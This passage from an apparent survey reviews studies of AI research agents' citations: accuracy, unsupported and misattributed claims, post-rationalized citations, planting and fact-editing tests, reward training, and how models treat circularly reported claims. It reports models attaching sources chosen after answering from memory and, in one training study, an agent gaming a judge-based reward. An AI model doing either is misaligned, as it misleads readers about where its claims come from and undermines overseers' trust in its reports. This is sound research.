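| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |

The accuracy figures are broadly in line with other studies, but the last column is hard to believe. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations. If 58 percent of the citations were accurate, three or four statements per answer had support. But the judge rated about seven statements per answer as relevant, and if 97.5 percent of those lacked support, fewer than one in five answers had a statement that was both relevant and supported. Nearly all of Perplexity's accurate citations would have to be attached to irrelevant statements. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3 percent in one place and 40.3 percent in another. These systems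 are more than a year old, so the paper's method is now more useful than its ranking.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

A cited source can exist without supporting the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong) audited 4,863 citations by three open-weight models that had tools for searching biomedical databases. Only about 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7 percent, did not exist. An LLM judge read the title and abstract of each real source and found that 15.9 percent did not support the claim at all. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put this at 10.6 percent. Published medical authors make this kind of error in about 8 percent of quotations.

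In one case, a model wrote that a Covid vaccine remained about 91 percent effective against symptomatic disease. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the PubMed number it gave was for an ophthalmology study.

The way these databases number their records probably explains part of the contrast between 0.7 and 15.9 percent. PubMed assigns numbers roughly in sequence, so most numbers below the latest one belong to a real paper, and a number that a model invents will usually match one. Trial registration numbers are much sparser, so invented ones usually match no record. GLM-5.1, the model that invented the most identifiers, mainly invented trial numbers. Some of the citations that count as "real but wrong" may therefore be invented numbers that matched a record by chance.

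The models had many chances to cite from memory. DeepSeek-V4, which supplied most of the citations, gave 31 percent of its answers on the main set of questions without calling a tool, so any identifier in those answers must have come from training.

Another 46.7 percent of the real citations partly supported their claims, and only 37.4 percent fully supported them. Some may have been rated partial because the judge saw only abstracts. But when 149 citations were judged against the full text, 16.1 percent gave no support, almost the same share as with abstracts.

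### The right evidence under the wrong citation

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, introduce DeepHalluBench, a benchmark that splits each agent's text into single claims and checks each claim against the page it cites. If that page doesn't support the claim, the checker searches everything else the agent retrieved during its research. The claim counts as misattributed if another retrieved page supports it and as fabricated if none does.

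| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |

The percentages are shares of all claims, including those the agent made during its research but left out of the report. For four of the six agents, misattribution was about as common as fabrication, or more common. Misattribution means the agent found a page that backed the claim but cited a different one.

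The rates don't describe ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues deliberately chose 100 questions likely to cause errors. They picked 75 on which two other agents had made the most mistakes and altered another 25 so that they had no answer. "Fabricated" is also a strong word for what the test detects, because a claim from training can be true even if the retrieved pages don't support it.

### Results for newer models

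Two studies from the second half of 2026 include newer models, but neither gives a simple figure for how often cited pages support the claims in reports based on open-web research.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored reports by nine research systems on 40 tasks. On evidence, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.1 out of 100, Kimi K3 76.6, Claude Opus 5 69.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 46.1. These scores combine the quality of the sources with how well they support the claims, and depend partly on comparisons with the other systems' reports, so they aren't the percentage of citations that support their claims.

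Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models the same sections of four medical guidelines for each of 222 questions. The models had to attach an exact quote to every claim, and the quote alone had to support every detail. When it didn't, a judge sometimes searched the rest of the supplied text for the missing evidence.

| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Quotes support the whole claim | Quotes or other supplied text support it |
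|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, but its quotes often supported only part of the claim. For example, it wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, but the quote it attached recommended aspirin without mentioning the week. Claude scored lower than GPT-5.4 partly because its sentences were longer, but it also scored lower on sentences of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that quotes must support every point, most of them improved.

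This setting was easy in one respect, because the questions came from the guidelines and the models did not have to find the evidence themselves. Research on the open web would probably produce more claims with no support.

### How reliable are the judges?

All of these support rates depend on LLM judges. The studies checked their judges against people in different ways.

| Study | What the judge compared with the claim | Items people checked | Agreement with people |
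|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Short quotes | 70 | Kappa 0.81 and 0.86 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Material the agent received | 50 | Kappa 0.62 |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Text of the web page | 100 | Correlation 0.62 |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Title and abstract | 50 | Kappa 0.29 and 0.51 |

Judges did best with short quotes, probably because they didn't have to find the relevant passage. But the rows are not strictly comparable. The *OpenBioRQ* sample deliberately included cases where the two judges disagreed, which would lower agreement. The person who checked it was not a medical expert and may have accepted papers that were on the right topic but did not establish the claim.

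Agreement between two judges is not good evidence that either is right. In *OpenBioRQ*, the two judges agreed with each other much more (kappa 0.76, on a different sample) than either did with the human. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 judgments by hand to adjust their judge, but did not report an agreement figure.

Even a fairly good judge can badly distort a low error rate. Let *p* be the true share of unsupported citations, and suppose the judge gets a fraction *e* of all cases wrong, whether the citation is good or bad. The judge then reports:

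reported share = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

If 10 percent of a report's citations are unsupported and the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, it will correctly flag 9 percent of the citations as unsupported and wrongly flag another 9 percent, for a total of 18 percent. If every citation were supported, it would still flag 10 percent.

This matters for DeepHalluBench, which reports fabrication rates of only 10 to 15 percent. Its checker was wrong on 4.8 percent of cases in one standard fact-checking test and 12.7 percent in another. The checker looks for support twice before it calls a cited claim fabricated, which should reduce false alarms. Zhan and colleagues also compared the checker with human labels for 20 research runs, but they used those labels to improve it, so the good final result isn't an independent test.

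When one judge scores every system, comparisons between systems are safer than absolute rates, unless the judge makes more mistakes with some writing styles than others. But comparing the quality of evidence in whole reports is difficult too. Wu and colleagues had people compare 80 pairs of reports and choose the better one or call a tie. On evidence, their evaluator agreed with them on only 47 pairs, its lowest agreement on any of the five qualities compared.

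### What support reveals about reading

A supported claim is only weak evidence that the agent read the page. Suppose an agent cites 100 pages, each for one claim, and opens 20 of them. The claim is supported by 17 of the 20 opened pages and 56 of the 80 unopened ones. The agent therefore opened 17 of the 73 supporting pages, or 23 percent, compared with 20 percent of all the pages it cited. It opened three of the 27 pages that didn't support the claim, or 11 percent.

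These numbers are invented, but many unopened pages could realistically support the claims they are cited for, since an agent can also get a fact from a snippet, another page or its training. In *OpenBioRQ*, GPT-5.5 met the pass mark on 56 percent of the hardest questions using only its training, compared with 60 percent when it could search. On the criteria for backing claims with real evidence, GLM-5.1 scored 19.3 out of 100 without tools and 17.1 with them. Both scores are low, but any correct citations GLM-5.1 gave without tools were to sources it had not read during the task.

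Whether a source that the agent did receive also shaped the claim is a separate question, which requires an experiment.

An unsupported claim doesn't show that the agent skipped the page either. It may have misunderstood or exaggerated what it read, or the page may have changed since. The experiment with medical guidelines gives the clearest evidence of this, because every model received the text. 63 percent of Claude Opus 5's claims weren't fully supported by the quotes it attached, but for about three quarters of those claims, the missing evidence was elsewhere in the text it had received.

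In the heart drug example, an agent might read the full paper, correctly report 50 deaths against 48, and then cite the abstract page by mistake. It would fail the support test even though it had read the right source.

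## Did the cited source shape the claim, or was it attached afterwards?

A page can support a claim that the model would have written without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, wrote a definition that takes this into account. Suppose a model has retrieved a set of documents *A*, writes a statement *s* and cites document *a* for it. The citation is faithful if three conditions hold:

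1. *a* belongs to *A*, so the model really retrieved it.
2. *a* supports *s*.
3. *a* causally affected *s*.

A checker can determine whether the first condition holds from a full trace, and whether the second holds by reading the document. The third depends on what the model would have written without the document, which neither the trace nor the report contains.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may remember the answer from training and then look for a document that agrees, in which case it will write the same sentence and cite the same document. This is *post-rationalization*, and a reader can't distinguish it from faithful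 citation unless the model cites a document that doesn't support the answer, such as the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

A post-rationalized citation can still help a reader who wants to check the claim. But a model that searches for support for a claim will often find it, even if most of the evidence contradicts the claim. In the heart drug example, a model that started from the claim that the drug cut deaths could cite the newspaper story and ignore the table in the paper.

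Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then run a second search for pages to cite. Most research agents write the claim and the citation together, so only an experiment can show whether the source shaped the claim.

### The planting test

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to other documents should not move it. Wallat and colleagues turned this idea into a test with four steps:

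1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The same model answers the question again, with the altered passage among the others.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

The copied words are fragments such as "Emperor penguin", which support nothing by themselves. A model that chooses citations by meaning should ignore them.

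The researchers first tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents. When they added the words to a passage about something else, the model cited that passage in 12 percent of cases. The rate was 57 percent for passages the model had rated relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for passages it had cited for other statements.

Command R+ is long out of date, and the paper's summary, that up to 57 percent of citations were post-rationalized, was too strong even at the time. The figure measures how often the model cited a doctored passage, which is different from the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. It also excludes the 30 to 37 percent of reruns in which the model didn't repeat the original statement. Including them would lower it to between 36 and 40 percent.

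### A control without planting

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model received five short passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers planted four consecutive words from its answer.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

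Counting such cases gives a raw rate, but the model might have cited some of the altered passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran a control without the planted words and subtracted the result:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of their test, they add the words to a passage that the model retrieved but did not cite. Removing the words restores the original input exactly. Because the model always chooses the most likely next token, it then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for the claim. The control rate is therefore zero, and the raw rate needs no correction.

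| Question set | Claims tested | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 52 | 14.0% | 10.4 to 17.8 |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 29 | 9.1% | 6.2 to 12.0 |
| HAGRID | 433 | 64 | 14.8% | 11.8 to 18.2 |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 25 | 2.9% | 1.8 to 3.9 |

The first three sets use Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its lower rate. Either way, a model's rate on one set of questions can't be assumed to hold in general.

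The control made a much bigger difference in another version, where Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in 79 to 90 percent of the new answers. This raw rate overstates post-rationalization because the researchers had chosen only passages that the original answers cited. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in all 69 answers without the planted words and in 58 of 69 with them. The attributable rates were negative on all four sets, from −10 to −21 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the rate was 11 to 20 percent, and only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

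The control doesn't explain why the main rate is so much lower than the 57 percent for Command R+. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations attached to the copied statement, so their figures don't obviously have the same artefact. The citation format may matter more, because Qwen had to give up its original citation to cite the altered passage, while Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement.

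### What does a moved citation prove?

In Khan and Bhuyan's test on Wikipedia questions, about one citation in seven moved when they planted matching words. They conclude that roughly one in seven is unfaithful, which is a broader claim than the test supports. In the Joker example, the model may have taken the name from the passage about Ledger both times and then chosen its citation by matching words. If so, the first citation was faithful and only the second was wrong.

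The test can also miss post-rationalization. A model would pass if it remembered Heath Ledger from training, attached the passage about him as a citation, and kept that citation after the planting. The share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized could therefore be higher or lower than the attributable rate.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage now contains the words of the claim. For example, "Heath Ledger plays the", added to the end of a text about the Joker, comes close to answering the question. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, where a model might give them extra weight.

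A moved citation is better evidence about how models choose citations than about where their answers come from. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied that choice inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, one at a time, to see which parts made a citation more or less likely.

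Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's decision to cite relied heavily on an early step that matches a name in the question with the same name in the document. The model's internal activity at the answer itself was not among the most important factors. They conclude that the model can choose a citation by a shortcut that runs in parallel with answering. When they amplified the relevant components by 20 percent, the model added more than 90 percent of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers barely changed.

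This result covers one model and questions about single facts. On questions that need several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1 percent to only 2.4 percent.

### Changing a fact in the passages

Changing the source can also show whether a claim depends on it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) chose numbers, mostly dates, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages it had received. They replaced the number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that then gives the false number must have used the passages, while one that repeats the original is presumably relying on memory.

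Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 when the edited passages dated the first iPhone to that year. But when the edited passages said the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, it still answered 1037 and cited those passages, even though they contradicted its answer.

| Model | Claims that kept the original number |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% |
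| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% |

The four largest models cited a source for 89 to 100 percent of the claims they made from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages, so a citation didn't show that a claim came from a source. Automatic support checks couldn't separate the two groups either. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the nature of post-rationalization, but the edited passages no longer contained the remembered numbers, so a good checker should have caught many of the claims from memory.

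More encouragingly, the models followed the passages in at least 84 percent of the cases with a clear outcome. They usually did so even when they could answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still reported the false number in 191 of them, or 87 percent. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models draw on the supplied text at almost the same rate, 87.1 percent, when memory would also suffice. That study instead used a classifier to infer the source of an answer from the model's internal activity.

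The rates in the table depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims counted as coming from memory was 4.6 percent when they moved it by two to five years, 8.2 percent for 18 to 40 years and 16.3 percent for 120 to 200 years. A model might rely on a page that gives the true date but sensibly reject one with an absurd date, such as 1967 for the iPhone. The test would then wrongly count the claim as coming from memory.

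The editing has to be thorough. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues left the passage titles unchanged, so the model could still read "2016" in a title above text they had changed to "2029". That mistake raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2 to 18.7 percent.

In a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false date but added a note that the source appeared to be wrong. If even larger models add such notes more often, their results on this test will be harder to interpret.

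### From fixed passages to agents that search

These experiments used small models and passages that the researchers chose. A research agent writes its own queries, decides what to open, and often uses a much larger model, so the percentages above may not apply to it.

Larger models can answer more questions from memory, which gives them more opportunity to attach a source afterwards. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 questions without search. A DeepSeek model answered 36.7 percent exactly right, compared with 18.6 percent for the smaller Qwen3-32B.

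On harder questions, memory helps much less. Liu and Zhu looked at 366 questions for which some of their agents had found a sufficient document and others had not. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, and the others 2.2 percent. But an agent can also use its memory to decide what to search for. It may guess an answer, search for it by name, then open and cite a page that confirms it. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their figures can't rule this out.

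Yi and colleagues studied small agents that did their own searching and reading. Their example of the protein FoxO3a, described earlier, came from an experiment on computing faults. Faulty graphics chips had produced slightly wrong search scores, and the researchers gave the same agent either the correct scores or the faulty ones. They selected 27 pairs of a fault and a scientific claim in which the fault changed the top ten search results, and repeated them in eight batches.

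In four of the combinations, Gemma 3 4B read and cited different evidence in every batch but reached the same correct verdict. With either set of scores, it did not cite the evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant. Qwen3.5-4B changed its citations in three combinations, again without changing its verdict. Two runs with the correct scores always agreed, so these differences were not random variation.

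With an earlier prompt, the faulty scores changed Gemma's verdict on the FoxO3a claim but not what it read or cited. This result fits van Dort and Heuss's suggestion that answering and citing are partly separate processes.

Yi and colleagues then hid the documents' titles and abstracts, leaving only their identifiers and search scores. In all 243 runs for each model, the agent answered that there was not enough information and cited nothing. This verdict differed from the one in the matching run with the text in 57 of 81 cases for Qwen and 28 of 40 for Gemma. In the remaining cases, the agent had given the same answer with the text.

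The text as a whole therefore did affect the verdict, although the sentence Gemma cited could be irrelevant. The test doesn't completely rule out memory, because an agent that knows the answer might decline to give it when it has nothing to cite. The evidence is also narrow, since the seven stable changes involve only two claims and both models are small. In a separate set of Qwen runs, which the researchers did not select for altered search results, faulty scores changed the citations in 5 of 382 cases, compared with 8 of 382 between two runs with correct scores.

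Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded a larger agent, built on GPT-5.4, as it searched the web for answers to everyday questions. They then replayed the conversations with one page altered and had the model regenerate only the final answer. In each test, two pages supported the same fact, so the model could legitimately cite either.

The altered page received 0.50 more citations per answer on average when it had headings and lists instead of continuous prose. The effect on whether the model cited the page at all was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Layout can therefore influence a larger model's citations even when the facts on the page stay the same. But the experiment measures only citations, so it doesn't show which page the model relied on.

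Selvam and Ghosh also reran a sample of the conversations without changing anything, and 15 percent of the decisions about whether to cite the page flipped. In a planting test on such an agent, the control would no longer be guaranteed to show zero change, and a single rerun in which 14 percent of citations moved would prove very little. Anyone running the test would have to run both the planted and the unplanted version many times.

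### Rewarding correct answers

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training strengthens behavior that earned a reward. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also makes citations more faithful by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it.

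| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The figures are attributable rates, so lower is better. None of the agents was clearly better than the original model. The only difference distinguishable from chance is R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. This makes sense, because a reward for the final answer is the same whichever passage the agent cites.

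The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. On Natural Questions, a drop that large would halve the original rate, so a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed. The agents had also learned to answer by searching but could not search during the test, and they might behave differently when they can choose their own evidence. Search-R1 declined to answer between 24 and 52 percent of the questions, depending on the set, compared with 17 to 37 percent for the original model.

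Rewarding an agent only for its answers may even weaken its dependence on evidence. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested agents on questions whose supporting evidence the researchers had deleted. After training that rewarded only answers, the agent declined to answer less than 15 percent of those questions, down from 47 percent.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Search-R1 with an added reward for reasoning that fits the retrieved text. After each search, a judge model assessed whether the agent's next piece of reasoning made proper use of the results. The average score on this measure rose from 0.608 to 0.697 across seven sets of questions, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1 to 44.7 percent. A score for how often the final answer appeared in the reasoning just before it also rose, from 0.808 to 0.869.

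The same judge model assigned the rewards and scored the trained agent, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning what that judge scores highly. When the researchers applied the new reward from the start of training, the judge's score rose to 0.766, but only 43.3 percent of answers were correct. They interpret this as the agent gaming the reward, and they got better answers by introducing it after the first round of training.

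Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, used a fixed set of documents for each question. They rewarded models for answering correctly, citing the right documents and following a set format. An LLM judge provided a further reward based on whether the written reasoning was consistent and matched the documents. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning passed the judge's overall check.

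| Question set | Before training | Trained without the judge's reward | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 58.5% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| HotpotQA | 83.3% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 76.9% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

The judge's reward contributed only about two of the 13 to 25 percentage points gained in total. Most of the improvement came from the simpler rewards, perhaps especially the one for citing the right documents. The share of correct answers on MuSiQue also rose, from 35.8 to 53.1 percent.

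*RSAT* (2026) found that a faithfulness reward was much more important for small models answering questions about tables. Without it, the faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.972 to 0.031 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The value of such a reward probably depends on whether the other rewards already push the model towards the right evidence.

None of these scores measures the causal condition in the definition. Liu and colleagues state that their score describes the written reasoning, not the process inside the model. A model could remember an answer, write reasoning that fits the documents and get a full score. Rewarding a model for such scores might therefore teach it to post-rationalize more convincingly. A model could also attach many citations to each claim so that at least one is likely to support it. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) limits how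 much its medical agent can retrieve for this reason.

Some newer methods reward dependence on the evidence more directly. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) calculates how likely the model was to write its reasoning after a search with the results visible and with them hidden, then bases the reward on the contrast. *Search-G1* (2026) rewards answers that are sensitive to deleting the evidence, but only on questions that the model can't answer without searching, so that training doesn't penalise it for what it already knows. The paper reports stronger dependence on evidence and fewer searches in its main comparisons, with competitive accuracy.

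Deletion is an imperfect signal, however. Abbas and colleagues tried to identify claims the model made from memory by removing one passage at a time and measuring how much less likely the model became to make the claim. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing a passage the model used changes little if another passage contains the same fact or the model remembers it. A reward based on deletion could therefore undervalue claims that several passages support.

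Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute and need no LLM judge, but they haven't yet trained a model this way. A model could also learn to ignore planted words and still answer from memory.

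## Can agents tell an original from repeated copies of it?

An agent can rely on several pages and still have only one source, because the pages may have copied one another. In *circular reporting*, many documents repeat a claim from a single origin, so it looks independently confirmed. Historians count two witnesses as separate sources only after showing that neither depends on the other. In a controlled test, only a few language models adjusted their confidence to account for such dependence. Agents that do their own searching also tend to trust a page that states an answer outright, even when the underlying records contradict it.

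### One guess and four confident copies

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on invented facts, which the models could not know from training. For each of 100 questions, the model received five short web pages that all gave the same answer. The original page was always a weak source, such as a blogger's hunch or an unsourced wiki edit, and the other four repeated its claim confidently. Every page showed its web domain and which of the other pages it cited.

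In one example, the pages all give 1204 as the year the town of Veramoor was founded, but their citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini answered that the date was "widely documented", while Claude Opus 4.8 answered that it came from a single anonymous guess.

Each model was prompted to answer the question and state how well established the answer was. A model failed if it presented the weak claim as established fact. An LLM judge graded the answers, and its verdicts matched those of the majority of five human annotators on all 72 answers they checked.

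A model could get a perfect score by doubting everything, so Jiao and colleagues also built 96 matched sets in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. For example, one claim about the melting point of an invented bronze came from a hobbyist with a garage furnace and no reliable thermometer. In the matched set, a laboratory report and a certified registry entry supported the claim instead.

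| Model | Weak claims called established | Sound claims called established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |

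Seven models judged 29 to 96 percent of the weak claims to be established. The other five did so for at most 5 percent and still accepted most of the sound claims. Sonnet's 79 percent is probably too low, because in 13 of its 20 rejections it objected to the placeholder web addresses, which end in ".example".

The models that failed most often relied on the number of pages that supported a claim. Among the six worst, 79 percent of the answers that called a weak claim established cited agreement between several sources. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that paraphrases of the same evidence can sway a model's answer, though larger models change their answers less. Zhan and colleagues report that six research agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly.

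The models did much better when a page explained the problem. In a third version, one of the copies included an editor's note stating that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source. With that note, no model described more than 4 percent of the claims as established.

Opus wrote the main set of scenarios and GPT-5.5 vetted it, and both scored zero on it, which looks suspicious. But when o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 30 new scenarios, all ten commercial models stayed on the same side of the divide. The exact percentages depended heavily on which model wrote the pages. GPT-4o-mini described 96 percent of the weak claims as established in Opus's scenarios, 37 percent in o3's and 47 percent in Gemini's.

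Jiao and colleagues collected the answers in June and July 2026, and newer models have since replaced even the best ones in the table. GPT-5 mini, a cheap model tested separately, classified none of the weak claims as established and accepted every sound one, so low cost doesn't explain the failures.

### When only the links differ

In the main test, a model can get the right answer without noticing any copying. The bronze hobbyist writes that he has no data, so a model that reads this may doubt the figure even if it would have trusted the same five pages without that sentence.

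Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of page sets, with every page in the same neutral tone. The two sets in a pair differ only in two citation links. In one set, all the links lead back to a single registry entry, and in the other, to two independent entries. The table shows how many claims out of 100 each model called established.

| Model | One origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
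| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 99 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Of the original twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus became much more confident when there were two origins. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested separately, did too. The table leaves out four of the twelve. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini called nearly every claim established in both versions, and the two Qwen models showed only small differences that could be chance.

 

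In the main test, Haiku and Sonnet judged almost none of the weak claims to be established, apparently because the weakness was stated in the origin itself. But here they accepted more than half of the claims with a single origin. When Jiao and colleagues rewrote the registry entries as personal guesses, no model in the panel judged more than 4 of 100 claims to be established, whether there was one guess or two.

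The test is meant to measure whether a model's confidence changes with the number of independent origins. Accepting a claim with one origin isn't necessarily a mistake, since a single registry entry may be good enough evidence for a date. A model with a very low or very high standard of proof could also notice that sources share an origin and still give the same answer whether there is one origin or several.

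### Knowing that a source is weak and acting on it

Some models can identify a weak origin when asked, but ignore it when they write an answer. Jiao and colleagues had each of four OpenAI models summarise the five pages, then write the answer in a second call that saw the summary but not the pages. In another version, the model also labelled the evidence as independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown, and the second call received that label with the summary.

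| Model | Weak cases labelled correctly | Called established, summary only | Called established, summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 |

GPT-4o correctly labelled 97 of 100 weak claims, yet 76 of 100 answers based only on its summary called the claim established. With the label attached, 3 of 100 did.

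Jiao and colleagues conclude that the judgment is "lost in the handoff, not in the model". This seems only partly right, because GPT-4o also called 72 of the weak claims established when it answered directly from the pages. Writing a summary for another call made the results only slightly worse. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o doesn't consider where the evidence came from unless asked, and the list of possible labels indicates what to look for.

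Giving a model more information about the links between pages doesn't necessarily help. On a subset of 30 weak claims, GPT-4o-mini still called 22 established after receiving a complete map of which page cited which. When it was told that the evidence had a single weak origin, it called none established.

The models nearly always follow the label, even when it is wrong, so a system that passes labels between agents is only as reliable as the model that assigns them. When Opus assigned the labels, the four models called none of 400 weak claims established and accepted all 384 sound ones. When a less reliable model assigned them, it wrongly described the sources as independent in 164 cases, and the four models called the claim established in 159 of those.

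### When the origin is missing

These tests leave out the hardest part of tracing a claim. The model received the original along with the copies, and each page listed its citations. On the open web, many pages don't name their sources, so an agent would have to infer copying from dates and similar wording, and then find the original.

Finding the original can greatly affect whether a model treats a claim as established. In a pilot with 30 claims, the original source for each claim included a caveat that the copies omitted. GPT-4o-mini called 2 of the claims established when it received the original and 23 when it received only the copies. Haiku called none established with the original and 5 with only the copies.

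Jiao and colleagues also ran GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, with a simulated search engine. In 60 runs with each of two models, the agent never retrieved the origin, though it was reachable in half of them. Its reports still named the origin every time, because the copies cited it. The agent called the claim established in all 60 runs with GPT-4o-mini and in 4 of 60 with Haiku.

The researchers tested models on 20 real claims that were false or unsupported and had spread through copying, such as the story that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. When given pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Opus presented one. Opus had an advantage because it had learned in training that some of the stories were false.

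Ten of these cases began with an unsourced edit to Wikipedia. In six, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had repeated its claim. Adding the original edit to the evidence didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which still presented 7 of the 10 claims as established. It apparently treated the edit as one more source that agreed. An agent therefore gains little from opening the original source if it doesn't notice that the source gives no evidence.

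### A false summary against true records

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents that search for themselves. One of its 100 questions asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No record states the answer, but an agent can work it out by combining the certificate list with the delivery times. A second set of records leads to the same supplier.

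The researchers ran each question twice. The second time, they added one short trade-press review that names a different supplier to the searchable collection. All the true records stayed in place.

| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it | Correct answers that became the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
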